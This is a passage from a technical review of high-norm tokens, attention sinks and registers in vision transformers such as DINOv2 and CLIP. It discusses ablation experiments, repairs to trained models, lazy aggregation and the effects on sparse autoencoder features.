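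Moving the high-norm activations leaves classification unchanged, slightly improves segmentation and depth estimation, and greatly improves object discovery in DINOv2. The object discovery method, LOST, links any two patches whose vectors have a positive similarity, then builds an object mask starting from the patch with the fewest links. A high-norm token on empty sky may resemble few other tokens and so become the starting point. On VOC 2007, moving the activations recovers 21.6 of the 24 points that separate the original model from the one with trained registers. Those two models come from separate training runs and could differ for many reasons, but the edited model has the same weights as the original, so its 21.6-point gain must come from moving the activations.

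OpenCLIP also has high-norm tokens, but it gains almost nothing on this test because its value vectors were already fairly clean in the background. Darcet and colleagues suggested that the outliers lie in the null space of OpenCLIP's value projection, so the matrix would map their unusual component to zero. Each score in the table is the best over keys, queries and values in the last four layers, so a model with clean values has little to gain. Analysts should therefore look for high-norm tokens in the vectors their analysis uses.

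### Covering text with high-norm tokens

A second experiment uses the edit to destroy information. CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a word written on an object makes the model misclassify it. For example, the model may classify an apple labelled "pizza" as a pizza. Jiang and colleagues took about 1,000 such photographs from the RTA-100 dataset, used text-recognition software to find the largest region of text in each, and moved the high-norm tokens of OpenAI's original CLIP model onto that region. The edit reduced the attack's success rate from 50.5 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the text with its mean colour instead reduced it to 7.6 per cent.

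This result supports the claim that high-norm tokens lose the content of their own patches. The probes in the previous section could show only that a linear model failed to recover that content, but here CLIP itself behaves as if the text were missing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the local information is lost from the computation rather than moved to other tokens.

The result is weaker evidence about side effects. The paper describes the edit as leaving the meaning of the rest of the image intact, but the test only compared each image's vector with the text vectors of the real label and the written one. Choosing between two labels is easy, and a model could pass this test even if the edit had blurred many finer distinctions. The edit also puts high-norm tokens on the whole text region, about a tenth of the image, which is several times the natural share reported for any model.

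### Why zeroing the neurons does damage

Switching off the register neurons is the simplest way to remove high-norm tokens, but it also reduces the model's accuracy. Jiang and colleagues tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 using zero-shot ImageNet classification, in which the model compares each image with the names of the 1,000 classes and gets no further training. Accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent, according to their appendix, a loss of 15.7 percentage points, or 22 per cent of the original accuracy. Their main text gives the loss as about 20 per cent. When they moved the same activations to a test-time register instead, accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent.

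The model evidently needs something that the register neurons provide, but either a patch or a blank token can receive it. A researcher who stopped at zero-ablation would rank the ten neurons among the most important in the network and might well treat them as evidence for whichever class was being studied. Another test in the same appendix counts against that interpretation. Jiang and colleagues recorded the key and value vectors of a test-time register in each attention head and averaged them over 1,000 images. They then removed the register, kept the register neurons at zero, and gave every head its average key and value as a fixed extra entry. Accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent, and no token in any layer had an outlying norm.

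A fixed key and value of this kind is an attention bias. With a bias, the output of a head for token *i* becomes

$$h_i = W_O\,\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j + e^{s'_i}\, v'}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s'_i}}$$

where $v_j$ is the value vector of token *j* and $s_{ij}$ is the score for the match between its key and the query of token *i*. The bias has the constant value vector $v'$, and its score $s'_i$ depends on the query but not on anything stored in another token. The bias can therefore have more influence on some tokens than on others, but what it transmits is the same for every image.

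The formula also shows how a token can be indispensable even if it carries no content. Suppose $v'$ is zero and the bias receives 90 per cent of the attention. The head then writes only a tenth of what it would write if it attended to the ordinary tokens alone. Without the bias, the weights on those tokens must sum to one, so each weight grows tenfold, and so does the head's output, which adds unwanted content to the stream. The removal assumption fails here because the token carried no evidence and only reduced the head's output.

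### Storage or attention bias

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models use high-norm tokens to store global information and retrieve it later. The rival account is that the tokens act as an attention bias, a near-constant entry that heads can attend to by default. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* proposed this account for language models and then tested it on vision models.

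Layer normalisation makes the bias account plausible. Suppose a token has 1,024 coordinates, one with the value 320 and the others with values of about 1 or −1. The whole vector has a length of about 322. Normalisation rescales it to a length of 32, which reduces the large coordinate to about 31.8 and the others to about 0.1 in magnitude. Without the extreme value, the others would have stayed at about 1. The image-specific information is therefore scaled down to a tenth of its usual size, and the next head receives mostly the one large coordinate, which hardly changes between images. The learned scale that follows normalisation could offset some of this, but the token's key and value still tend towards constants.

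The example may also explain why the probes and the ablations seem to give conflicting results. The small coordinates still contain the information about the image, and a probe can learn large weights for them. But an attention head must use the same weights for all tokens, and it receives that information only weakly.

Two tests on vision models favour the bias account. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* changed the two largest massive activations in CLIP's Large model at layer 13, where they first appear. Setting them to zero significantly reduced zero-shot accuracy, but setting them to their mean values made almost no difference. The other test, on the DINOv2 models trained with four registers, replaced every register's vector at the output of every layer with its mean over 10,000 ImageNet images, which removes anything the registers could store about a particular image.

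| DINOv2 with trained registers | Original accuracy (%) | Registers fixed at their means (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.9 | 81.7 |
| Base | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Large | 86.3 | 86.2 |
| giant | 87.0 | 87.0 |

The differences are no larger than 0.2 points and go in both directions. Together with the recovery from 55.6 to 71.3 per cent in OpenCLIP, this is good evidence that ImageNet classification doesn't depend on what these tokens store about the image.

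This is weaker evidence that the models never use the stored information. A model may carry the same content in two places, such as a register and [CLS], in which case deleting one would change little. All these tests also measure only classification, not whether segmentation or depth estimation suffers when the registers become constant. The fixed-register test used models trained with registers, so its result may not hold for the high-norm patches in the original DINOv2.

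Trained registers may also do more than provide a bias. Jiang and colleagues combined the four registers of DINOv2's Large model into a single artificial token by taking the value with the largest magnitude in each coordinate. Its contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with the contribution of all four registers. They infer that the registers probably serve mainly to hold large activations, but that other mechanisms may contribute.

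The evidence favors the attention bias over storage as the explanation for why zeroing does so much harm, at least for classification with CLIP and its open counterpart. The tokens do store information, but there is much less evidence that the model depends on that information.

### Sinks that suppress and sinks that broadcast

High-norm tokens are one kind of attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common explanation for sinks, which is that a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and a token with little content is a harmless place for it.

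The survey also includes low information in its definition of a sink and lists background patches as the typical case in vision transformers. The pixels of those patches fit this definition, but their tokens hold a lot of information about the rest of the image. The survey also quotes a detection threshold that cannot work for most images. It requires a token to receive 1,000 times the average total attention. Each token distributes a total of one, so the average received is also one, and no token in an image with 257 tokens can receive more than 257.

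Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that sinks which look identical in an attention map can do two different things. In the first case, the sink's value vector is close to zero, which lets a head add almost nothing by attending to it. They call this an adaptive NOP, after the "no operation" processor instruction. In the second case, the value vector has a normal size and the head adds nearly the same vector to every token, which they call a broadcast.

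A short calculation shows why a no-op sink must have a small value. Suppose that a head gives at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention to the sink, that its output has a length of at most $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the sink's own contribution cannot exceed $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$, and

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

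If 95 per cent of the attention goes to the sink, the output has a norm of at most 0.1, and the other value vectors have norms of at most 10, then the sink's value vector has a norm of at most about 0.63. An analyst can therefore distinguish the two kinds of sink by measuring value vectors, which an attention map does not show.

Fesser and colleagues first produced each kind of sink in small transformers trained on random vectors. A head that had to change only some tokens learned to send 99.3 per cent of its attention to a spare token when it should do nothing, and only 1.2 per cent otherwise. The spare token's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Another small model had to copy the content of one selected token to all positions, and it learned to use that token as a sink. When they replaced the sink's value in the model's second layer with the one from a different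 input, the output moved towards that input's content, and this change had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the ideal change. So a transformer can use a sink to distribute input-specific information, as the storage account requires, but these experiments don't show whether large vision models do so.

DINOv2's giant model has both kinds of sink. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly have value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, which fits the no-op. Sinks in the deeper layers mostly have value vectors of normal length and produce nearly identical updates across tokens, which fits the broadcast. Fesser and colleagues also found that in several models [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers and patch tokens are the main sinks in later ones. A sink is therefore not always a high-norm patch, and removing high-norm patches leaves the early [CLS] sinks in place.

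Fesser and colleagues then edited the sinks in pretrained models and measured how much the patch tokens changed in the last layer. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero, or swapping it for a sink value from another image, had little effect. Giving the sink an ordinary value, or preventing heads from attending to it, caused much larger changes. For broadcast sinks, setting the value to zero changed the patch tokens substantially, but replacing it with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from another image, changed them much less than inserting an ordinary value did. They conclude that the broadcast is largely the same for every image in the heads they tested.

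This is the closest thing to a direct test of retrieval, and it too favours the bias explanation over storage. It also extends the evidence beyond classification, because it measured effects on the patch tokens themselves. It doesn't rule out storage, since the swaps still had some effect, though a smaller one, and the test may have missed some heads that read image-specific content from a high-norm token.

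In the version of the giant model trained with registers, the registers absorb most of the attention that had gone to patch and [CLS] sinks. These register sinks are mostly no-ops, but a smaller group broadcasts. Fesser and colleagues describe this as relocating the computation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* similarly reports that the same model's massive activations occur only in the third of its four registers, which also receives most of the attention from [CLS] in the last layer.

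### What comes only from language models

Much of the confidence in the bias account comes from language models, where the effects are far larger. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is about 10,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that setting four such activations to zero in one layer cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent and made the model useless at predicting text. Setting them to their means left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, and setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the largest activations in vision transformers are generally below 500, so the size of the damage in LLaMA2 is a poor guide to the damage in a vision model.

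The only training experiment with explicit attention biases in this work used GPT-2, a small language model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* compares three versions that performed equally well. Massive activations developed in the standard version and in one with an extra token at the start of the text, but not in one that gave each attention head a learned extra key and value. If vision models behave the same way, learned biases would remove the extreme values that registers only relocate. The repair with averaged keys and values in OpenCLIP also suggests this, but that model wasn't trained with the biases.

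Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, separate massive activations from attention sinks in the Llama and Qwen families of language models. One or two early blocks, usually MLPs, add the extreme values to the residual stream, where they persist until one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. Changing how the model normalises its activations removed the massive activations but kept the sinks, and either could be removed without making the model worse at language. On this account, the two occur together because of how the models are built, not because either requires the other.

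Parts of this resemble what happens in vision transformers. Their norms also jump after an MLP, and the highest patch norm in DINOv2's Large model drops again in the last layer. But the cancelling blocks, the independent removal of sinks and massive activations, and the proposal that sinks make certain heads concentrate on nearby words all come from research on language models. The proposal in particular may not transfer, because an image has no reading order and every patch can attend to every other.

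### Other repairs of finished models

Jiang and colleagues describe two methods, both earlier than test-time registers, for repairing a model without training it from scratch. *Improving Image Clustering with Artifacts Attenuation via Inference-Time Attention Engineering* (Nakamura, Nozawa and colleagues, 2024) changes the attention in the last layer while the model runs, which improved the grouping of similar images. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) fine-tunes DINOv2 to correct the defect.

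An edit to the last layer may be enough for someone who only needs a better output, but it changes very little for someone studying the model's internals. Every earlier layer computes what it did before, so a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer would still receive the same high-norm tokens, and any circuit that ran through them still would.

Fine-tuning can correct the problem in earlier layers, but it changes the weights, so features and circuits found in the original model may not exist in the new one. If a circuit changes, the cause could be the repair or anything else the extra training altered. Fine-tuning is therefore reasonable for an analyst who will study only the repaired model, but it is a poor way to test whether high-norm tokens distorted an earlier result.

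A test-time register preserves the weights and cleans the patch tokens from the edited layers onwards, but the high norm and strong attention remain on a token that belongs to no patch. An analysis must either handle this token's very long vector or leave out something the model needs. The fixed attention bias also removes the long vector, but Jiang and colleagues call that method preliminary and tested its accuracy only on zero-shot classification with OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Both methods depend on finding the right neurons. Jiang and colleagues used 100 of roughly 100,000 neurons in the image encoder of the vision-language model LLaVA, compared with ten in OpenCLIP's Base model, so each new model needs its own search and a check that the patch norms are back to normal.

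## What changes when models are trained with registers

Adding a test-time register does not change a trained model's weights. Darcet and colleagues' method, proposed two years earlier, requires training a new model with registers. Because these spare tokens are available from the first training step, the model is less likely to repurpose background patches.

### How a trained register works

The model adds trained registers to the sequence just after it converts the patches into vectors. Like [CLS], each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image. With four registers, a 224 × 224 image has 261 tokens instead of 257. The registers pass through every attention block and MLP alongside the other tokens. After the last layer, the model discards them and outputs only [CLS] and the patch tokens, during both training and inference.

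The training objective does not use a register's final vector, so a register can affect the loss only through attention, and the objective does not specify what it should hold. Darcet and colleagues credit the mechanism to the Memory Transformer, a 2020 language model that used similar tokens to improve translation. Four registers add less than 2 per cent to the model's computation, and sixteen add about 6 per cent.

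"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model trained with and without four registers: a Base-sized DeiT-III trained on labelled images, an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 trained on licensed images with captions, and a Large DINOv2 trained on images without labels. In all three, registers removed the outlying norms from the patch tokens. The paper also measured the registers' norms in DINOv2 only, and found that the high norms had moved to the registers.

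Each cell in the table shows the result without registers on the left and with registers on the right. The tests are the same as in the table for test-time registers.

| Test | DeiT-III | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 84.7 / 84.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | 84.3 / 84.8 |
| ADE20K segmentation (mean overlap, %) | 38.9 / 39.1 | 26.6 / 26.7 | 46.6 / 47.9 |
| NYU depth error (lower is better) | 0.511 / 0.512 | 0.702 / 0.661 | 0.378 / 0.366 |
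| VOC 2007 object discovery (%) | 11.7 / 27.1 | 38.8 / 37.1 | 35.3 / 55.4 |
| VOC 2012 object discovery (%) | 13.1 / 32.7 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 40.2 / 60.0 |
| COCO 20k object discovery (%) | 10.7 / 25.1 | 31.0 / 27.9 | 26.9 / 42.0 |

Registers hardly affect classification. They improve DINOv2's segmentation by 1.3 points and do almost nothing for DeiT-III's or OpenCLIP's. The large gains are in object discovery, where DeiT-III's scores more than double and DINOv2's rise by 15 to 20 points. OpenCLIP's scores fall by 1.7 to 3.1 points across the three object-discovery datasets. LOST, the object-discovery method, used OpenCLIP's value vectors, which were already fairly clean. This explains why the scores didn't rise but not why they fell. The fall may just be variation between training runs, since the comparison has only one model of each kind.

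Even with registers, DINOv2 scores 55.4 per cent on VOC 2007, below the older DINO's 61.9 per cent, so high-norm patches were evidently not the only thing limiting its performance on this task.

Darcet and colleagues trained the Large DINOv2 with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. A single register removed the visible artifacts from the attention maps and gave most of the improvement in segmentation and depth estimation. Those two tasks seemed to have an optimal number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy improved as the number grew. They used four registers in all their other experiments.

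Further probes suggest that the register takes over the role of the high-norm patches. In a DINOv2 model without registers, a classifier given one high-norm token recognised 73.3 per cent of aeroplane types. In a model with one register, a classifier given only the register recognised 71.1 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary patches changed little, from 15.5 per cent without the register to 14.5 per cent with it. Ordinary patches also kept about as much local information, since a position probe was 66.3 per cent accurate on those of a model without registers and 65.8 per cent accurate on the patches of a model with four.

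A model trained with registers lacks the small group of patch tokens whose contents have little to do with their image locations, but its patch tokens are no more local than the ordinary patch tokens of a model trained without registers.

A model can also learn an attention bias from the start of training. In GPT-2, this bias was a learned key and value in each head, and it prevented massive activations. *DINOv3* reports a similar trial on a 7-billion-parameter vision model trained for 150,000 steps. The bias reduced the problem but left some high-norm patches that did not appear in the version with four registers. Adding a learned constant vector to the attention output instead removed the clear outliers but raised patch norms in general.

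### Lazy aggregation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a late symptom of a more general problem. Many training objectives depend only on a summary of the whole image, so they provide no direct information about where the object is. Photographs usually contain many background patches, and attention allows any patch to receive content from any other. According to Shi and colleagues, the easiest way for the model to reduce its loss is to spread information about the object over these background tokens and build the summary from them. They call this behaviour lazy aggregation.

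To measure it, they define the Patch Score of a patch as the cosine similarity between its final vector $x_p$ and the final [CLS] vector $c$:

$$S_p = \frac{x_p \cdot c}{\lVert x_p\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The second measure, Point-in-Box, is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the object's bounding box. It uses ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object. If the box covers 40 per cent of an image, a randomly chosen patch has a 40 per cent chance of being inside it, so even an uninformative Patch Score would give a Point-in-Box result well above zero.

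The table compares vision transformers with ResNets, convolutional networks that build features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ResNets have no [CLS] token, so the average over all positions takes its place.

| Training | Model | High-norm tokens | Point-in-Box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ResNet | no | 68.4 |
| Labels | ViT | yes | 42.7 |
| Labels | ViT with registers | no | 41.5 |
| DINO | ResNet | no | 71.1 |
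| DINO | ViT | no | 45.3 |
| OpenCLIP | ResNet | no | 53.9 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT | yes | 39.8 |
| OpenCLIP | ViT with registers | no | 37.6 |

Training with registers removes the high norms but does not raise Point-in-Box scores in either comparison. The DINO transformer never had high-norm tokens and still scores far below its convolutional counterpart.

Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on labels. Masking up to 70 per cent of the patches, starting with the highest Patch Scores, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the same share of low-scoring patches reduced accuracy by up to 60 per cent. They think the first result supports the claim that the model relies on background patches to represent the object. But the test shows only that the model doesn't need the background pixels. Masking a patch's pixels may not remove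 its token, and attention could still fill that token with information about the object.

Two further experiments changed the proposed causes during training. Increasing the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background tokens by about 10 per cent. Point-in-Box rose from 44 to 52 per cent, but accuracy fell from 62 to 55 per cent. In a Small model, restricting attention in every layer to small windows raised Point-in-Box from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent and lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. Both results fit the account, but the altered models were also considerably less accurate, so they differ from the originals in more than how they use the background.

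### Building the summary from selected patches

The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model forms its summary. Instead of reading out a [CLS] token that has taken part in attention, it computes the summary directly from the final patch vectors. For each patch *i*, it smooths the vector across its coordinates with a low-pass filter, which gives $\hat{x}_i$. It then scores every coordinate *j*:

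$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_{ij}}{\lvert \hat{x}_{ij} - x_{ij}\rvert + \varepsilon}$$

The score is high when the smoothed value is positive and close to the original. For each coordinate, the model selects the *K* patches with the highest scores and averages their original values. Different coordinates of the summary can therefore come from different patches.

With this method, Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 per cent for the model trained on labels, from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO. (The paper's two tables differ slightly on DINO's starting score.) CLIP also became much better at using text to label image regions, a task it had no further training for. Its overlap score on a version of the VOC dataset rose from 49.0 to 75.0 per cent for the Base model and from 17.1 to 72.4 per cent for the Large one.

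Shi and colleagues' reason for using the filter is less convincing than their results. They argue that the vectors of foreground patches vary less from one coordinate to the next. But the coordinates of a transformer's vectors have no natural order, so it's unclear why neighbouring ones should be similar, unless training with the filter causes the model to arrange them that way.

Their own ablation, which compares ways of forming the summary in an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 with 196 patches, suggests that the filter contributes fairly little on VOC.

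| How the model forms the summary | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC segmentation (%) | COCO segmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 53.1 | 71.9 | 12.2 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 49 | 55.8 | 75.8 | 18.5 |
| LaSt-ViT, *K* = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 | 18.0 |

Taking the largest value in each coordinate, without any filter, produces 61 of the 65 points gained on VOC and more than half of the gain on COCO. Averaging all patches produces almost none of the gain, even though it also connects the patch vectors directly to the training objective. The improvement therefore comes mainly from drawing the summary from a few selected patches. This supports the central idea of lazy aggregation, that when a model can use every patch equally, training does little to keep the object's information in the patches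 that cover the object.

### Whether the two artifacts are the same

Shi and colleagues use "artifact" for a background patch with a high Patch Score, which is different from a high-norm token. The Patch Score divides by the vector's length, so making a token ten times longer doesn't change its score. High-norm tokens also made up only about 2 per cent of patches in the giant DINOv2, whereas in the masking test, high-scoring patches that the classifier didn't need covered more than half of the image.

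The timing also seems to differ. Point-in-Box was low from the start of training and stayed at roughly 42 to 44 per cent while the classifier improved, whereas high-norm tokens appeared in DINOv2 only after a third of training. These measurements come from different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The register results are better evidence. If high-norm tokens were the main reason the top-scoring patch so often lies outside the box, removing them should have moved Point-in-Box towards the ResNet's score, and it did not.

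High-norm tokens may still often receive high Patch Scores, because they hold information about the whole image and so may resemble [CLS]. Counting how often the top-scoring patch is also a high-norm token would test this. Shi and colleagues go further and claim that high norms develop out of lazy aggregation, citing as evidence that LaSt-ViT removed them without registers. That result is compatible with their claim but does not establish it, because LaSt-ViT also removes the need for attention to gather the summary into [CLS], which alone might stop high-norm tokens from forming.

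Other evidence suggests that patch tokens have problems beyond high norms. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trained a Large DINOv2 with an attention bias, which suppresses high-norm tokens, and then trained a version with separate normalisation weights for [CLS] and the patches. The average segmentation score rose from 64.5 to 65.6 per cent and depth error fell from 1.232 to 1.178, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4 to 85.1 per cent. Marouani and colleagues attribute the improvement to less interference between global and local features. Whatever the reason, a model with normal patch norms can still have patch features that a different design would improve.

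A clean norm map therefore doesn't show that features belong to the patches where they are active. Registers address the few tokens that are easy to identify by their high norm. If lazy aggregation is real, much of the background also carries smaller amounts of information about the object, which neither a norm cutoff nor registers will remove.

### Adding registers by distillation

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, and most people work with existing models. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to a trained model by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network. Both networks start from the same weights. The teacher stays frozen, and the student receives 16 new registers.

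The method depends on the observation that artifacts do not move with the image. If the picture shifts two patches to the right, the features of the dog shift with it, but an artifact in the sky may turn up elsewhere or disappear. The training procedure has four steps:

1. Make ten versions of an image, the original and nine with random shifts and flips.
2. Run all ten through the teacher and move the resulting patch vectors back to their original places.
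3. Average the ten vectors at each place. An artifact that occurs there in only one version now contributes a tenth of the result.
4. Train the student to produce these averages from the original image alone, matching both their direction and their length.

Chen and colleagues train only the registers, the position embeddings, the layer that converts pixels into vectors and the final transformer layer. This training requires no labels.

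In linear-probe tests on ADE20K segmentation, scores rose from 37.7 to 39.3 per cent for OpenCLIP, from 36.8 to 39.2 for DFN-CLIP (a version of CLIP trained on filtered data) and from 47.8 to 48.7 for DINOv2. DINOv2's depth error fell from 0.457 to 0.431. For segmentation from text alone, the student distilled from OpenAI's CLIP averaged 41.9 per cent over eight benchmarks, compared with 32.2 per cent for the basic method it is built on. But its teacher used a modified attention layer that scores 39.4 per cent without distillation, so the student improved on the teacher's method by only about 2.4 points.

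The consistent gains are good evidence that the procedure improves patch features, but weaker evidence about the registers' contribution, because the segmentation tests lack a student with the same retrained layers and no registers. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues isolated the registers' effect by training only the registers. Adding one brought the student's features substantially closer to the averaged targets, and using more than four helped little.

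Chen and colleagues found that artifact patches in OpenAI's CLIP and in OpenCLIP mostly had lower norms than their surroundings, although other researchers find high-norm tokens in the same families. The results may differ because the norms were measured in different places. For CLIP models, the student outputs value vectors from the last layer, and a token with a very large norm in the residual stream can have a short value vector if the value projection maps its unusual component to nearly zero. For DINOv2, Chen and colleagues report high-norm artifacts, but they used the Base size, in which Darcet and colleagues found no separate high-norm group.

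Distillation keeps most of the original weights, so the student is more similar to the original than a model trained from scratch. However, the retrained position embeddings and pixel layer change the input to every block, and the loss compares only final features, so it does not require the middle layers to have normal norms. Anyone studying a middle layer needs to measure it again in the student.

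### Registers as useful outputs

Most models discard their registers, but *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps them. It is a transformer that takes several photographs or video frames and estimates the depth of every pixel and the position of every camera. Each image has sixteen registers. In a quarter of the layers that normally connect all the images, only registers can attend to one another. The registers collect information from the other images in these layers, and later layers pass it to the patches of each register's own image.

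This restriction barely affected the error in the reconstructed 3D points, which rose from 0.071 to 0.073. Wang and colleagues also tried a version in which patches could get information about other images only through registers. Accuracy fell to about the level of the previous model, VGGT, but the system still worked, so the registers in that version must hold information specific to the scene.

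The registers were also useful outside the model. Wang and colleagues gave them as extra input to a robot-control model, with VGGT-Ω frozen, and the average success rate on a set of simulated tasks rose from 97.1 to 98.5 per cent. In another test, they fine-tuned VGGT-Ω so that a small network reading only the registers could match videos to written descriptions. The network chose the right description from about a hundred for 76.8 per cent of the videos. These results show that registers can hold useful content, but not that they are the best place to find it, because neither test compares them with patch tokens from the same model.

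This differs from DINOv2, where replacing every register with its average over many images changed ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. A token called a register may therefore be an attention bias, a store of information or both. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* reports that in DINOv2 Small, replacing one register with a mean changed the patch representations very little, but replacing a second changed them drastically and brought back outlier-like spots in the attention maps. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny change in accuracy when all four registers are fixed at their means, unless the two experiments computed the means differently or classification is insensitive to the damage.

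Register tokens make circuit analysis easier because they have fixed positions in the sequence. An analyst knows in advance which four of the 261 tokens to record, ablate or show as separate nodes, but has to find high-norm patches again in every image.

### Comparing separately trained models

If a circuit found in a standard model is different or missing in the version with registers, high-norm tokens may not be the cause. The two versions come from separate training runs, and even two runs of the same design can reach similar accuracy with different internal parts.

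Individual neurons have no fixed identity across runs. If $P$ is any matrix that reorders the neurons of an MLP and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, then, leaving out bias terms,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x)$$

Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function a model computes, so neuron 408 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 408 in another. The same is true of attention heads within a layer. An analyst can try to match components by how they behave on the same images, but a component may have no counterpart in the other model, or its function may be split among several components.

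Registers also seem to be associated with changes throughout the model. Marouani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between [CLS] and the patches after the normalisation step before attention. It was strongly negative in the original DINOv2 but close to zero in the versions with registers or an attention bias. Because two different remedies had the same effect, the change is probably due to them rather than to chance in one training run. Attention heads therefore receive differently arranged inputs in models with and without these remedies, even on patches that never had a high norm.

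Benchmark scores are easier to compare than circuits. DINOv2's segmentation improved with registers in the pair of models that Darcet and colleagues trained, in the public models that Jiang and colleagues tested, and when a register was added at test time. Together, these results make it likely that moving the high norms into registers causes the improvement. The same three comparisons may not give matching results for a circuit.

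A fair comparison of circuits would need several training runs of each design, because circuits may also differ between runs of the same design. If the circuit for "dog" in a standard model shared 60 per cent of its matched components with the one in a register model, but two standard models with different random starting weights shared only 62 per cent, little of the difference could be attributed to registers. Where several runs are too expensive, a test-time register is the better way to find out whether high-norm patches distorted a particular circuit. A model trained with registers is a sensible choice for a new analysis, provided that the conclusions are about that model.

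## Effects on sparse autoencoder features

An SAE's training loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors over all the recorded token vectors, so a few very long vectors can have a large effect on it, even though layer normalisation removes most of the effect of their length on the vision model's own blocks.

### Why long vectors dominate the loss

If an image has 256 patch tokens, 250 with a norm of 1 and six with a norm of 10, the high-norm tokens contribute 6 × 10² = 600 to the total squared norm and the others contribute 250. The high-norm tokens are then 2.3 per cent of the patch tokens but account for 600/850, or about 71 per cent, of the total squared norm.

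If a reconstruction misses a fraction $u$ of a token's squared norm, that token adds $u\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the loss. Lowering $u$ by one percentage point on the six long tokens reduces the loss by 6, while the same improvement on all 250 ordinary tokens reduces it by only 2.5. The gradient has a similar imbalance. For one token, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the dictionary direction $d_i$ of feature *i* is

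$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation. At the same relative accuracy, a token ten times as long has ten times the activation and ten times the error, so its gradient is a hundred times as large.

Dividing every vector by the same number does not reduce the long tokens' share, because it shrinks the 600 and the 250 by the same factor. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* scales its data this way, dividing by the root of the mean squared norm. In the example, that is √(850/256), or 1.82, which leaves ordinary tokens with a norm of 0.55, long tokens with a norm of 5.5, and the long tokens' share at 71 per cent. A global factor does let settings such as the sparsity penalty carry over between layers, but it can harm ordinary patches if the long tokens help to set it. For a single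 feature that matches part of a token with strength $a$, the loss $(a-z)^2+\lambda z$ is smallest at $z=a-\lambda/2$, so the penalty removes any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$. When ordinary vectors shrink to 0.55, more of their features fall below that threshold.

The imbalance is greatest at the start of training. Most of a high-norm token's extra norm lies in a few fixed coordinates, so one or two features can reconstruct nearly all of it. Suppose the SAE later misses 0.1 per cent of the squared norm on high-norm tokens and 17 per cent on ordinary ones. The high-norm tokens then add 0.6 to the loss and the ordinary tokens add 42.5, so ordinary tokens account for most of the loss from then on. The 71 per cent figure therefore does not predict how much of the dictionary the high-norm tokens will occupy.

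### What an overall score can hide

Researchers usually judge an SAE by the fraction of variance it explains, pooled over all tokens. At the point just described, the total error is 43.1 out of 850. With squared norm as a proxy for variance, the SAE explains 95 per cent overall but misses 17 per cent of every ordinary patch.

*Beyond Semantics* measured something close to this. Its SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. The average is 30 per token. The paper reports results for all tokens and, separately, for those above a norm cutoff chosen for each model. Each cell below shows all tokens on the left and high-norm tokens on the right.

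| Model | Unexplained variance (%) | Cosine similarity | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Base (16-pixel patches) | 9.9 / 2.1 | 0.923 / 0.998 | 30.2 / 13.1 |
| CLIP Large | 17.6 / 4.2 | 0.873 / 0.999 | 29.3 / 14.2 |
| DINOv2 Base | 3.9 / 0.1 | 0.911 / 0.999 | 29.4 / 7.3 |
| DINOv2 giant | 6.2 / 0.2 | 0.912 / 0.999 | 30.7 / 28.7 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 3.0 / 0.1 | 0.948 / 0.999 | 30.0 / 13.2 |
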